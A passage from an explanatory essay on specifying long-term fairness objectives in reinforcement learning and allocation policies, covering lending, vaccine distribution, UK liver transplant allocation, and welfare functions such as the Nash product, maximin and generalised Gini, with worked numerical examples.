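A ratio of two sums is also awkward to train on, because reinforcement learning is designed to maximize a single sum of rewards. Xu and colleagues solve this with the quotient rule from calculus, which splits the effect of a decision into its effects on supply and on demand. Suppose the red group's expected supply is 60 and its expected demand is 100. An extra unit of supply raises the group's benefit rate by 1/100, or 0.01, while an extra unit of demand lowers it by about 60/100², or 0.006. The algorithm estimates both effects over all future steps and uses them to adjust the advantage of each decision.

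In lending, the resulting policy had 87.5 per cent less bias than one trained for profit alone. In the monitoring task, weighting fairness more heavily slowed training but reduced bias and slightly increased the final reward.

The same arithmetic explains why a measure of equal opportunity can improve when refusals leave fewer people able to repay. If the red group loses one unit of demand, its rate rises from 60/100 to about 60/99. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not control demand, and they show how to add terms to the objective that control it.

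### When to take the measurement

Even when the running totals are correct, somebody has to decide when to compare them. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a programme that distributes 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The programme could send 20,000 doses a month to country A for the first two months and to country B for the last two, or it could send each country 10,000 a month throughout. The first plan may be cheaper, but both deliver 40,000 doses to each country. The table adds a plan in which the countries take turns.

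| Plan | Country A's lead after each month (thousands of doses) | Lead at the end | Leads added up every two months | Leads added up every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20, 40, 20, 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Alternate months | 20, 0, 20, 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Equal shares every month | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alamdari and colleagues use the term long-term fairness when the totals are compared at the end. Periodic fairness compares them at regular intervals, and anytime fairness compares them at every step. Bounded fairness compares them whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the delivery of each million doses. All three plans are perfectly fair in the long term, but only the plan with equal monthly shares is perfectly fair at every step.

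The difference matters for vaccines because a late dose can't undo an infection. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm accounted for past deliveries.

A planner could also combine the comparisons in different ways, such as averaging them or looking only at the worst month. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up how far each party has been above or below the average. If A goes first, country B is 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and then 0 doses below the average, which adds up to −40,000. Catching up at the end does not compensate B for having waited, because the total is still −40,000. B would have to be ahead for a while to balance it.

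### What a fair policy has to remember

A policy based only on the present cannot make up for past treatment. Suppose two customers are always waiting at a doughnut shop, which bakes one doughnut at a time. A server who remembers nothing can do no better than toss a coin, and after 100 doughnuts one customer will be ahead by about 8 on average. A server who remembers who got the last one can alternate, so the lead never exceeds 1. The lending policy of Yu and colleagues has the same limitation as the server who remembers nothing, because it uses only the applicant's score and group.

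The usual remedy is to add a record of the past to the state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only when the measure of how well each party is doing takes a limited number of values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute it from the history. Whose turn it is meets both conditions, but a running total that can grow forever does not. A bank can still store totals for a process that ends.

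A larger memory slows learning because the algorithm rarely encounters any particular combination of present state and past record. Alamdari and colleagues propose a method that uses each experience to learn about several possible records. If the server gives the first customer a doughnut when the tally is 3 to 5, the algorithm also computes what would have followed from tallies of 4 to 4 and 5 to 3. It can do this because the rule for updating the record is known.

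The method scored higher on fairness than the other learning methods in two tests. One was a shop with five customers who came and went, and the other was simulated lending where the bank had to earn a profit margin of at least 10 per cent. Every method met the profit target, so in this case better use of memory improved fairness while the bank still earned its required margin.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the record should fade instead. Each party's remembered benefit is

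$$Z_t=\gamma_pZ_{t-1}+u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the benefit received at step $t$ and $\gamma_p$ is a discount factor for the past. With $\gamma_p=1$ the policy remembers everything, and with $\gamma_p=0$ it remembers nothing. With $\gamma_p=0.9$ a benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and with 0.99 in about 69. If no single benefit exceeds 1, the remembered total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma_p)$, which is 10 when $\gamma_p=0.9$, so the memory stays small however long the process runs.

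Their argument for forgetting is partly about newcomers. Suppose Alice is alone for ten steps and receives one item at each step, and then Bob arrives. A policy with perfect memory that always helps whoever has less will give Bob the next ten items. Kumar and Yeoh think this could be unfair to Alice, whose earlier items took nothing from Bob. With $\gamma_p=0.9$, Alice's remembered total is 6.5 when Bob arrives, and it keeps shrinking. Bob gets the next five items, and then Alice gets one.

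However, the formula does not record why Bob had nothing. If the allocator had excluded Bob for those ten steps, the numbers would be the same, but Bob's claim to catch up would be much stronger. With one step a year and $\gamma_p=0.9$, an exclusion 20 years ago has 12 per cent of its original weight. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research showing that people discount distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. This describes how people tend to judge, but does not establish that a group's claim should weaken at the same rate.

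They also argue that learning with perfect memory fails over long periods. In their experiment, an allocator hands out two items per step to ten recipients, two of whom always benefit a lot from them. An allocator with perfect memory learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it did no better than one with no memory. Allocators with a fading memory learned to be fair at every run length, though they needed a slow fade of about 0.99 when the goal was to help the worst-off recipient.

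The failure may be due more to how the allocator stored the past than to remembering it. Its network received raw totals, which grow very large over 10,000 steps. Alamdari and colleagues also tried storing only each party's lead over the worst-off, which keeps the numbers small when the parties are treated evenly and still preserves every inequality. Kumar and Yeoh compared fading memory only with raw totals and with no memory. Until somebody tests the alternatives over equally long runs, it would be premature to let old claims lapse because an algorithm has trouble learning from them.

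### The destination and the way there

Some researchers accept unequal or worse treatment for a time because they expect it to lead to a better state. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), Yin, Raab and colleagues look for a policy that minimizes total loss over a fixed number of steps while keeping total unfairness within a limit. Loss might mean refused applicants who would have repaid. If the limit is 5 over 100 steps, the policy could score 0.5 for unfairness in each of the first ten steps and zero afterwards.

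In one of the paper's simulations, accepting more people makes fewer people qualified later, which is the "lack of motivation" effect from the previous section. A short-sighted classifier accepts many people to find more of the qualified ones immediately. The learned policy accepts fewer at first, qualification rates rise in both groups, and its average loss over the whole run is lower. In another simulation, based on census data, short-sighted policies made the groups' qualification rates diverge, while the learned policies raised both.

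Yin and colleagues built a preference about timing into one of their two algorithms. At step τ of $H$, it minimises

$$\left(1-\frac{\tau}{H}\right)\times\text{loss}+\frac{\tau}{H}\times\text{unfairness}$$

In a run of 150 steps, an unfairness score of 0.2 adds 0.02 to the objective at step 15 and 0.18 at step 135. People affected at step 15 are treated just as unequally as those at step 135, but their treatment counts a ninth as much. Yin and colleagues chose this weighting because strict fairness at every step can lead a population to a bad equilibrium.

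Their other algorithm learns while it is in use. Its excess loss and excess unfairness, added up over all runs, are guaranteed to grow no faster than the square root of the number of runs. Four times as many runs can at most double the bound, so the average excess per run shrinks. The guarantee does not cover how the algorithm treats any particular person early on, and it depends on assumptions about the population that Yin and colleagues say real settings often violate.

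Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, start from the destination. A policymaker specifies what a fair final state would look like, and an optimiser searches for one fixed policy that leads there. The mathematics comes from the theory of Markov chains. If people can eventually move from any score to any other, and the moves do not follow a fixed cycle, the distribution of scores converges to a single stationary distribution from any starting point. This distribution μ satisfies

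$$\mu=\mu P$$

where $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between scores under the policy. Applying the policy for another round leaves μ unchanged.

Suppose scores are either low or high. Under a fast policy, 20 per cent of people with low scores move up each round and 10 per cent of those with high scores move down. Under a slow policy, the figures are 2 and 1 per cent. Both policies eventually leave two-thirds of each group with high scores, the point at which moves up and down balance. If 90 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B start with high scores, the gap after five rounds is about 10 percentage points under the fast policy and 52 under the slow one. Under both policies, the share of group A with high scores eventually falls from 90 to 67 per cent. A requirement that covers only the final state does not distinguish between the two policies or account for group A's loss.

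The intended final state may also be hard to reach. Rateike and colleagues simulated repeated decisions based on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, aiming for an equal-opportunity gap of at most 0.01 in the final state.

| What the policymaker knew about how people respond | Gap in the final state | Gaps added up over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.009 | 3.3 |
| Estimates from past records | 0.070 | 13.0 |
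| Nothing at first, learning during use | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| Estimates from past records, updated during use | 0.010 | 5.1 |

Using only past records left a gap seven times the target. Even with full knowledge, the gap added up to 3.3 over 200 steps. Two hundred steps at the final gap would add up to only 1.8, so the remaining 1.5 came from larger gaps on the way to the final state.

One advantage of a fixed policy over yearly retraining is that two people with the same features have the same chance of acceptance, whether they apply this year or in ten years. Rateike and colleagues argue that frequent updates break this consistency and can undermine trust.

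### Who pays for the transition

The people who bear the early losses may not be the ones who benefit later. If the same borrowers come back every year, those who lose at first can gain later. But Yin and colleagues, for instance, describe a population by its shares of qualified people, and those shares can rise even if the people refused at the start never apply again.

Suppose 100 qualified people apply for loans every year. A steady policy accepts 50 of them each year. A transition policy accepts 30 a year for five years and 60 a year after that.

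| | Steady policy | Transition policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted over 10 years | 500 | 450 |
| Over 15 years | 750 | 750 |
| Over 20 years | 1,000 | 1,050 |

A planner who looks ten years ahead will choose the steady policy, and one who looks twenty years ahead will choose the transition. With no end date, the discount factor decides. The transition costs 20 acceptances in each of the first five years and gains 10 in every later year. The first five years carry a share $1-\gamma^5$ of the total weight, so the two policies tie when

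$$20\,(1-\gamma^5)=10\,\gamma^5,\quad\text{or}\quad\gamma^5=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

This gives γ ≈ 0.92, so a planner with γ = 0.95 prefers the transition and one with γ = 0.90 does not, even though both make the same forecasts.

A bank has a financial reason to discount future income, because it can invest money it receives today. Giving a wrongful refusal less weight because it happens in ten years is harder to justify. A better reason to discount is that distant forecasts are often wrong. But that is a reason to doubt the predicted gains, and so to hesitate before imposing losses now that are sure to happen.

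Adding up acceptances also ignores who gets them. Someone who did not know which of the twenty years they would apply in might choose the transition, because it gives them a 52.5 per cent chance overall instead of 50. Someone more worried about applying in a bad year would choose the steady policy, because their chance in its worst year is 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the transition's worst year. Both choices are reasonable. A person who already knows that they must apply in year 2 has a clear objection to the transition, and giving strangers better odds in year 12 does not remove it. Yin and colleagues concede that such losses may be hard to justify to the people affected.

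Rateike and colleagues also point out that people whose urgent needs go unmet may change their behaviour, so the policy may no longer lead to its intended final state. They suggest protecting people during the transition, for instance with subsidies. In the two-score example, raising half of group B's low scorers to the high score at the start would cut the initial gap from 60 points to 25. It would not change the final state, which depends only on the probabilities of moving up and down.

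Subsidies of this kind need careful targeting. When Rateike and colleagues shifted the scores of three simulated populations early on, two came closer to equal treatment, but the third moved further from it and took longer to reach it. Changing how people move between scores has a lasting effect. When refused applicants received advice on how to qualify next time, the share of likely repayers who got loans in the final state rose from about 81 to 94 per cent.

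In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) discuss the transitional drawbacks of quotas for women on company boards, which several European countries already have. These laws typically require boards to be 30 to 40 per cent women within a few years, but don't dictate individual appointments. Companies may pass over men who are better qualified by the current criteria, and colleagues may take women less seriously because a quota helped to select them. Schwöbel and Remmers argue that such a measure should tackle the causes of inequality and become redundant. If a company needs the quota as much in year 20 as in year 1, it has met the target every year without changing who can compete for the seats. The same test would suit a lending policy that requires early sacrifices, because it gives the people who bear them a date by which to expect results.

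### A five-year horizon for liver transplants

In the UK, the choice of a time horizon has affected who receives a donated liver. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced a national scheme that offers livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. According to the organisation's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme matches each liver to the patient likely to benefit most. It aimed to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

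The score covers only the next five years. Patient groups explain in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) that longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, and they object that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens, taking benefit to mean the years a patient would live with a transplant minus the years they would live without one.

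| | Years with a transplant | Years without | Benefit over a lifetime | Benefit within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 25 | 40 | 3 | 37 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Patient aged 60 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The younger patient gains far more over a lifetime, but the score counts only the first five years, when the older patient gains twice as much. The score therefore mostly measures who would die soonest.

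The scheme did well at first by its own objectives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of its first two years, found that deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplantation did not worsen. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, equalised mortality across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. People who measure fairness by equal mortality could call this an improvement, while those who think a 25-year-old has more life to lose could call it a serious injustice.

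The five-year limit may not be the whole explanation, since PSC Support and the other patient groups also raise concerns about the weight the formula gives to age itself. A longer horizon would favour younger patients, some of whom could survive longer without a transplant, over older patients who could not, and it would rely on forecasts that are harder to check. But the limit came from a shortage of data, and the patient groups now ask for more weight on later years because more data are available.

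NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. The scheme is still part of the organisation's allocation policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect in October 2025. A formal review has since finished, and the organisation's *Medical Director Bulletin*, apparently from late 2025, says that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will oversee the implementation of its results. The organisation's statisticians are helping to evaluate and carry out any changes the review requires, with the stated aim that no patients should be disadvantaged.

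## How utility and fairness are traded against each other

After a lender chooses a time horizon, it still has to decide how much total benefit to give up for a more even distribution. Suppose it can choose among three policies, which give members of groups A and B these average benefits over the whole period.

| Policy (A, B) | Sum | Product | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 12 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
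| (7, 4) | 11 | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

A lender that maximises the sum of the benefits chooses (10, 2). One that maximises their product chooses (7, 4), and one that maximises the smaller benefit chooses (5, 5). The lenders agree on all the facts and none has made a mistake, but they differ in how they weigh total benefit, or utility, against equality. A specification can express this weighting as a penalty, a constraint or a welfare function.

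### Penalties

With utility $U$, gap Δ and a penalty weight λ, the lender's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ U(\pi)-\lambda\,\Delta(\pi)$$

The three policies then score 12 − 8λ, 11 − 3λ and 10. The best choice is (10, 2) if the weight λ is below 0.2, (7, 4) if it is between 0.2 and one third, and (5, 5) if it is higher. The weight is the most total benefit worth giving up to close the gap by one unit. Moving from (10, 2) to (7, 4) reduces total benefit by one unit and closes the gap by five, a loss of 0.2 per unit. Moving on to (5, 5) reduces total benefit by another unit but closes the gap by only three, a loss of one third per unit.

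Nothing in the optimisation says which weight is right, any more than it did for the weights that Yu and colleagues set by hand.

High weights can also cause levelling down. Suppose the lender could choose (6, 5), which gives group A more than (5, 5) and takes nothing from group B. The score of (5, 5) is 10 at any weight, while (6, 5) scores 10.5 with a weight of 0.5 and 9 with a weight of 2. Each extra unit for the better-off group adds 1 to the sum and λ to the penalty, so with any weight above 1 the lender raises the score by holding that group back.

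A penalty can also make fairness seem to require a larger loss of utility than it does. In simulations by Rateike and colleagues, short-sighted policies with penalty weights of 1 and 2 reduced unfairness but accumulated negative utility. A policy designed for the long term kept unfairness very low and still accumulated positive utility, though less than a short-sighted policy with no fairness requirement.

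### Constraints

A constraint can limit the gap, but a floor for each group avoids rewarding equal poverty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ U(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g(\pi)\ge\alpha\ \text{ for every group } g$$

Here $V_g$ is the benefit to group $g$ and α is the floor. A floor of 3 rules out (10, 2), so the lender chooses (7, 4). A floor of 4.5 leaves only (5, 5), and no option meets a floor of 6. A floor also implies an exchange rate between the groups' benefits. Raising it from 2 to 3 takes three units from group A and gives two to group B, while raising it from 4 to 5 takes two units from A and gives one to B.

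Algorithms often turn the constraint back into a penalty. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, set up training as a game between a learner and a regulator. The learner maximises

$$V^{\text{tot}}(\pi)+\sum_g\lambda_g\,\big(V_g(\pi)-\alpha\big)$$

and the regulator puts weight on the group furthest below the floor. The algorithm therefore finds the weights, but people still have to choose α.

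In Eaton and colleagues' experiment, an agent moves around a network whose nodes belong to three groups. Each step earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for the group the agent is visiting. Without a minimum reward for each group, the agent goes to a node in the most rewarding group and stays there. With a minimum of 0.04 per step for every group, it spreads its visits almost evenly across the nodes. Ignoring the steps it needs to move around, the agent has to spend 40 per cent of its time on the least rewarding group and 20 per cent on the middle one, and its total reward falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per step. As Eaton and colleagues raised the minimum, the total kept falling until all the groups earned the same.

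A constraint does not reward a policy for doing better than the limit, a weakness already seen in the lender of Palit and colleagues. For example, a lender with a floor of 2 has no reason to prefer (7, 4) to (10, 2), even though (7, 4) would double group B's benefit while reducing the total by one unit.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function combines the groups' benefits into one number to maximise:

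$$\max_{\pi}\ W\big(V_1(\pi),\dots,V_n(\pi)\big)$$

The sum is the utilitarian welfare function, the product is the Nash welfare function, and the minimum is the egalitarian or maximin function, which many authors call Rawlsian after John Rawls. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) explains the utilitarian and egalitarian functions with a story about a demon who designs a society and then has to live in it. The demon should maximise the average benefit if an angel assigns its place at random, and the minimum benefit if the angel always picks the worst place.

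Two families of functions fill the space between these extremes. The power mean is

$$W_p(v)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the power mean is the average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. In the example, as $p$ falls, the choice changes from (10, 2) to (7, 4) at about $p=0.62$, and then to (5, 5) at about $p=-1.5$.

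The generalised Gini function sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$W_w(v)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i^{\uparrow},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0$$

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) chose the generalized Gini welfare function in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* because it has three properties. It never scores a policy higher than an alternative if the policy is worse for some users and better for none. Its score doesn't depend on which user receives which utility, and the score rises when a better-off user transfers utility to a worse-off one and still remains the better off of the two. Nearly equal weights bring the function close to the sum of the users' utilities, and a first weight close to 1 brings it close to the minimum.

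With two groups whose weights add up to 1, the Gini function is a gap penalty in another form. If the worse-off group has weight $w$, then

$$w\cdot\min+(1-w)\cdot\max=\tfrac12\big[\text{sum}-(2w-1)\cdot\text{gap}\big]$$

The choice changes at $w=0.6$ and $w=2/3$, which correspond to the penalty weights of 0.2 and one third. Someone still has to choose $w$, but because it is below 1, the implied penalty weight is also below 1, so the Gini function never rewards levelling down.

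Maximising the sum and maximising the minimum both have well-known weaknesses. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising the sum favours (10, 0) over (4, 4). They imagine a delivery company whose system neglects some districts. Its engineers increase the reward for deliveries there, and the system starts to neglect other districts instead. Maximising the minimum favours (4.1, 4.1) over (50, 4), and as Cousins and colleagues note, a group that is very hard to help may absorb all the effort. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's complaint that Rawls's theory is too averse to risk. Someone equally likely to land in either group would expect 27 under (50, 4), so choosing (4.1, 4.1) to avoid a possible loss of 0.1 seems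 too cautious.

A single function may also be wrong for some circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) considers a planner who has one ventilator to allocate and wants to maximise total welfare in a crisis but help the worse-off patient in normal times. Whether there is a crisis depends on the level of welfare, which depends on who gets the ventilator. If the planner applies the rule for normal times, total welfare may fall so low that the crisis rule should have applied. The planner therefore needs a rule that remains consistent when the resulting allocation determines whether there is a crisis.

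Sometimes the choice of function makes little difference. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compares cash transfers designed to minimise the poverty gap with transfers designed to maximise the average logarithm of consumption. With budgets large enough to cut poverty to 1 per cent in each country, the poverty-gap transfers achieved only 1 per cent less welfare. The two objectives are similar because the logarithm gives most weight to the poorest people. The percentage also depends on the unit of consumption. Counting in cents instead of dollars adds about 4.6 to every logarithm, so the same loss becomes a smaller percentage of the total.

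### Fair on average, unfair every time

Suppose the lender can also run (2, 10) and tosses a coin to choose between it and (10, 2) for the whole period. Each group then gets 6 on average, so the gap between their averages is zero and the coin toss satisfies a constraint that each group must get at least 5 on average. But whichever way the coin lands, one group gets only 2.

How the coin toss compares with the other policies depends on whether the lender averages before or after applying the welfare function. If $R$ stands for the groups' benefits in one run, the options are

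$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[W(R)\big]$$

The first measures fairness before the draw, by what each group can expect, and the second measures it after the draw, by what each group gets.

| | Product, before the draw | Product, after the draw | Minimum, before the draw | Minimum, after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 36 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| (7, 4) | 28 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
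| (5, 5) | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Fan and colleagues judge fairness by the outcomes of each run, because a policy judged on its expected outcomes could pass as fair while being unfair in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, that only the welfare of the expected benefits can properly guarantee fair treatment.

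The case for judging fairness before the draw is strongest when the benefit cannot be divided. If two equally sick patients need the same ventilator, one of them will get nothing, so the minimum benefit after the draw is always zero. By that measure, tossing a coin is no better than always choosing the patient from group A. Before the draw, however, the coin gives each patient a 50% chance, while the fixed rule gives the patient from group B no chance.

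How often the same people face the draw also matters. If the lender tossed a coin each month to decide that month's benefits, each group's average over 100 months would fall between 5.2 and 6.8 about 95 per cent of the time. If a single toss settles the policy for ten years, the losing group gets the lower benefit for all ten, even though its expected benefit was 6.

Training can produce such a lottery unintentionally. The algorithms of Eaton and colleagues return a probability distribution over policies that meets the constraints on average, but they warn that any single policy drawn from it may violate the constraints badly. They address this by counting shortfalls without letting surpluses cancel them. With a floor of 5, (10, 2) leaves group B 3 short and (2, 10) puts it 5 above, so its average is above the floor. If surpluses count as zero, the average shortfall is 1.5 and the coin toss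 violates the constraint.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) combines the two standards by applying one function to the outcome of each run, averaging the results, and then applying a second function across the averages. For example, the lender could take the logarithm of each group's benefit in every run, average the logarithms, and maximise the lower average. The coin toss would then be worth as much to each group as a guaranteed benefit of about 4.5. It would rank above (7, 4), where group B gets 4, because it treats the groups alike, but below (5, 5), because it exposes both groups to risk.

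The best policy is much harder to compute when the lender judges after the draw. Fan and colleagues prove that for the Nash function, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best expected welfare unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof converts a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a decision process that hands out one item per step. An efficient method exists if the lender judges before the draw, so the version that a coin toss can satisfy is also the easier one to compute.

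Fan and colleagues propose a learning algorithm that tracks what each user has received so far, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, it achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. Optimizing a weighted sum of the routes' rewards achieved the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route.

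Past benefits can also change which policy is best. If group B has already received 6 units in the example, the totals become (10, 8), (7, 10) and (5, 11), and the policy (10, 2) has the highest sum, product and minimum. A lender that resets its count of benefits halfway through may therefore abandon a plan that was fair over the whole period. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer show that this can happen with the Gini function when future rewards are discounted.

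### The axioms behind the Nash product

Another way to choose a welfare function is to agree on some principles and see which functions satisfy them. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapt four axioms from economics to repeated decisions. They prove that, if every state has at least four possible actions, only the Nash product and functions that rank policies in the same order satisfy all four axioms. The result is only as persuasive as the axioms, and Mandal and Gan did not ask the public about them.

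Mandal and Gan's first axiom, Pareto optimality, requires a policy to score higher if it is better for some group and worse for none. The minimum violates this axiom because it gives (5, 5) and (6, 5) the same score. Most people would probably accept the axiom, though someone who cares about relative standing might object to an advantage for group A that group B doesn't share. Applying it to each step separately is riskier, since what everybody prefers today may leave everybody worse off later. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) notes that a local version of the axiom fails in such dynamic settings. Mandal and Gan avoid the problem by comparing totals over a whole run.

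Anonymity requires that swapping the groups' names leave the score unchanged. This is appealing when the groups have equal claims, but (10, 2) and (2, 10) then score the same even if lenders excluded group B for decades, and many people would think that history matters. The axiom also gives every group the same weight whatever its size, so the result can depend on how the groups are defined. Suppose the lender records group A as two groups, each with the same average benefit as before. The products become 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 for the first policy, 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 for the second and 125 for the third. The lender now chooses (10, 2) instead of (7, 4), although nobody's benefit under either policy has changed.

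Continuity requires that if one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two matches its score. This rules out absolute limits. Someone who thinks no gain to group A could justify leaving group B below 3 would score a policy much lower as soon as it left group B below that level, and no mixture would reach the scores in between. Many people seem to hold such views about basic medical care.

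The remaining axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality, is the main reason the axioms lead to the product. Under it, the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between their benefits for each group, so changing the unit of one group's benefit makes no difference. The table shows which policy the lender chooses when it multiplies group B's benefits by ten, and when it adds 10 to the benefits of both groups.

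| The lender maximises | Original benefits | Group B's benefits × 10 | 10 added to both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | (10, 2) |
| Product | (7, 4) | (7, 4) | (10, 2) |
| Minimum | (5, 5) | (10, 2) | (5, 5) |

Only the product leads to the same choice after the change of unit. This is an advantage if the benefits are satisfaction ratings that nobody knows how to compare across groups. It is less attractive if the benefits are loans or years of life, which people can compare. Under the product, doubling group B's loans from 2 to 4 exactly makes up for halving group A's from 100 to 50, and the public might well disagree with that trade.

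The last column shows that the product depends on where the lender sets zero. Adding 10, which could represent the income people would have had anyway, changes the choice to (10, 2). The lender has to decide what counts as no benefit, because the axioms do not specify it.

The ratio axiom also implies that two policies with the same average benefits must have the same score. The coin toss between (10, 2) and (2, 10) must therefore score the same as a policy that gives both groups 6 every time. Anyone who thinks the certain 6 is better has to reject the axiom.

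Mandal and Gan also prove that under the policy with the highest product, each of $n$ groups gets at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the policy with the highest minimum. The guarantee is half for two groups but only a tenth for ten, and they construct cases in which a group gets barely more than the guaranteed share.

"Specifying Objectives in Long-Term Fairness Problems" also finds that the loss during learning can grow exponentially with the number of groups for the Nash product, but not for the minimum or the Gini function. Much of this growth comes from the scale of the product. If each group can earn up to 100, the product can reach 10,000 with two groups and a trillion with six, so the same relative error is a far larger absolute loss with six groups.

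### When helping the worst-off first raises the total

So far, raising the minimum has reduced the total benefit. Public services face the same choice, and sometimes state one priority but measure another. According to *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), the official rule in homelessness services is to help the most vulnerable household first, but evaluations often measure how many households stay housed, which favours those likely to improve most.

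Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, show that helping the worst-off first can also produce more total welfare in the long run. Their model has $N$ people and enough resources to help $M$ of them at each step. Person $i$ has welfare $U_i$, which might be income, and it changes on average by

$$a_i\,f_i(U_i)-(1-a_i)\,g_i(U_i)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the person gets help and 0 otherwise. Help raises welfare by $f_i$, and without help welfare falls by $g_i$. The policy that Wu and colleagues call Rawlsian helps the people with the lowest welfare. The one they call utilitarian helps those for whom help makes the biggest immediate difference, $f_i+g_i$. They also test variants that use less information.

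The utilitarian policy is misleadingly named because it looks only one step ahead. A planner who maximised long-run total welfare would do at least as well on that measure as one who helps the worst-off first, since helping the worst-off first would be among the planner's options.

The result needs three main conditions, besides some technical ones:

- Better-off people gain at least as much from help as worse-off people, and lose no more without it. Wu and colleagues call this the Matthew effect.
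- The highest and lowest possible gains and losses are the same for everybody.
- Resources are sufficient for survival. Even when gains are at their lowest, $f^-$, and losses at their highest, $g^+$, help outweighs decline: $Mf^->(N-M)g^+$.

Under these conditions, the average gains per person and step approach

$$\text{worst-off first: }\ \frac{M}{N}f^+-\frac{N-M}{N}g^-\qquad\quad\text{biggest effect first: }\ \frac{M}{N}f^+-\frac{N-M}{N}g^+$$

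where $f^+$ is the highest gain and $g^-$ the lowest loss. Suppose a planner can help one of ten people at each step. Help raises a person's welfare by between 20 and 30, and going without lowers it by between 1 and 2. The survival condition holds, because 20 is more than 9 × 2. Helping the worst-off first gradually lifts everybody to the level where help brings 30 and going without costs only 1, so the average gain approaches 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. Helping where the immediate effect is biggest ends with the same person getting help every time, because that person's rising welfare keeps increasing the effect. The other nine lose 2 at every step, and the average gain is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2.

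The ranking reverses if resources are too scarce to keep everybody from declining, and the policy that looks fairer then produces less welfare. Suppose help adds only between 4 and 8. Spreading it around leaves everybody in decline, where a person gains 4 when helped and loses 2 otherwise, for an average change of −1.4. Concentrating it on one person, who then gains 8 at every step, gives an average change of −1.0.

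Wu and colleagues also ran simulations that started from US household incomes, with invented gains and losses. Helping the worst-off first did worse initially but overtook the other policy after a few hundred steps. Anyone who stopped the evaluation early would have chosen the wrong policy for the long run. Helping the worst-off first kept its long-run advantage when people differed moderately in how much they could gain or lose.

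The advantage comes more from spreading help around than from seeking out the worst-off. Choosing people at random produces the same long-run average, but reaches it more slowly when the planner can help only one person at a time. How losses vary with welfare matters most. If everybody loses the same amount without help, the policies perform equally well in the simulations, and if better-off people lose more, helping where the effect is biggest does better.

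Wu and colleagues suggest that planners can estimate these patterns from pilot projects or long-running surveys. They point to Austria, which in 2020 introduced a system that predicts job seekers' chances of finding work and offers the most support to those with middling chances. Whether this raises or lowers total welfare over time depends largely on how fast people with the poorest chances fall further behind without support.

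## What people accept, and how it differs from the computed optimum

A planner can use a welfare function to rank policies without asking the people affected. When researchers do ask, people's answers depend on more than how much each group receives. People may object to a policy's outcome, to the procedure behind it, or to its legitimacy, meaning the decision-maker's right to use it. A borrower may think the refusal of a loan was correct but resent that nobody explained it. A welfare claimant may find a fraud check accurate and well explained but still believe that a city has no right to profile claimants with software.

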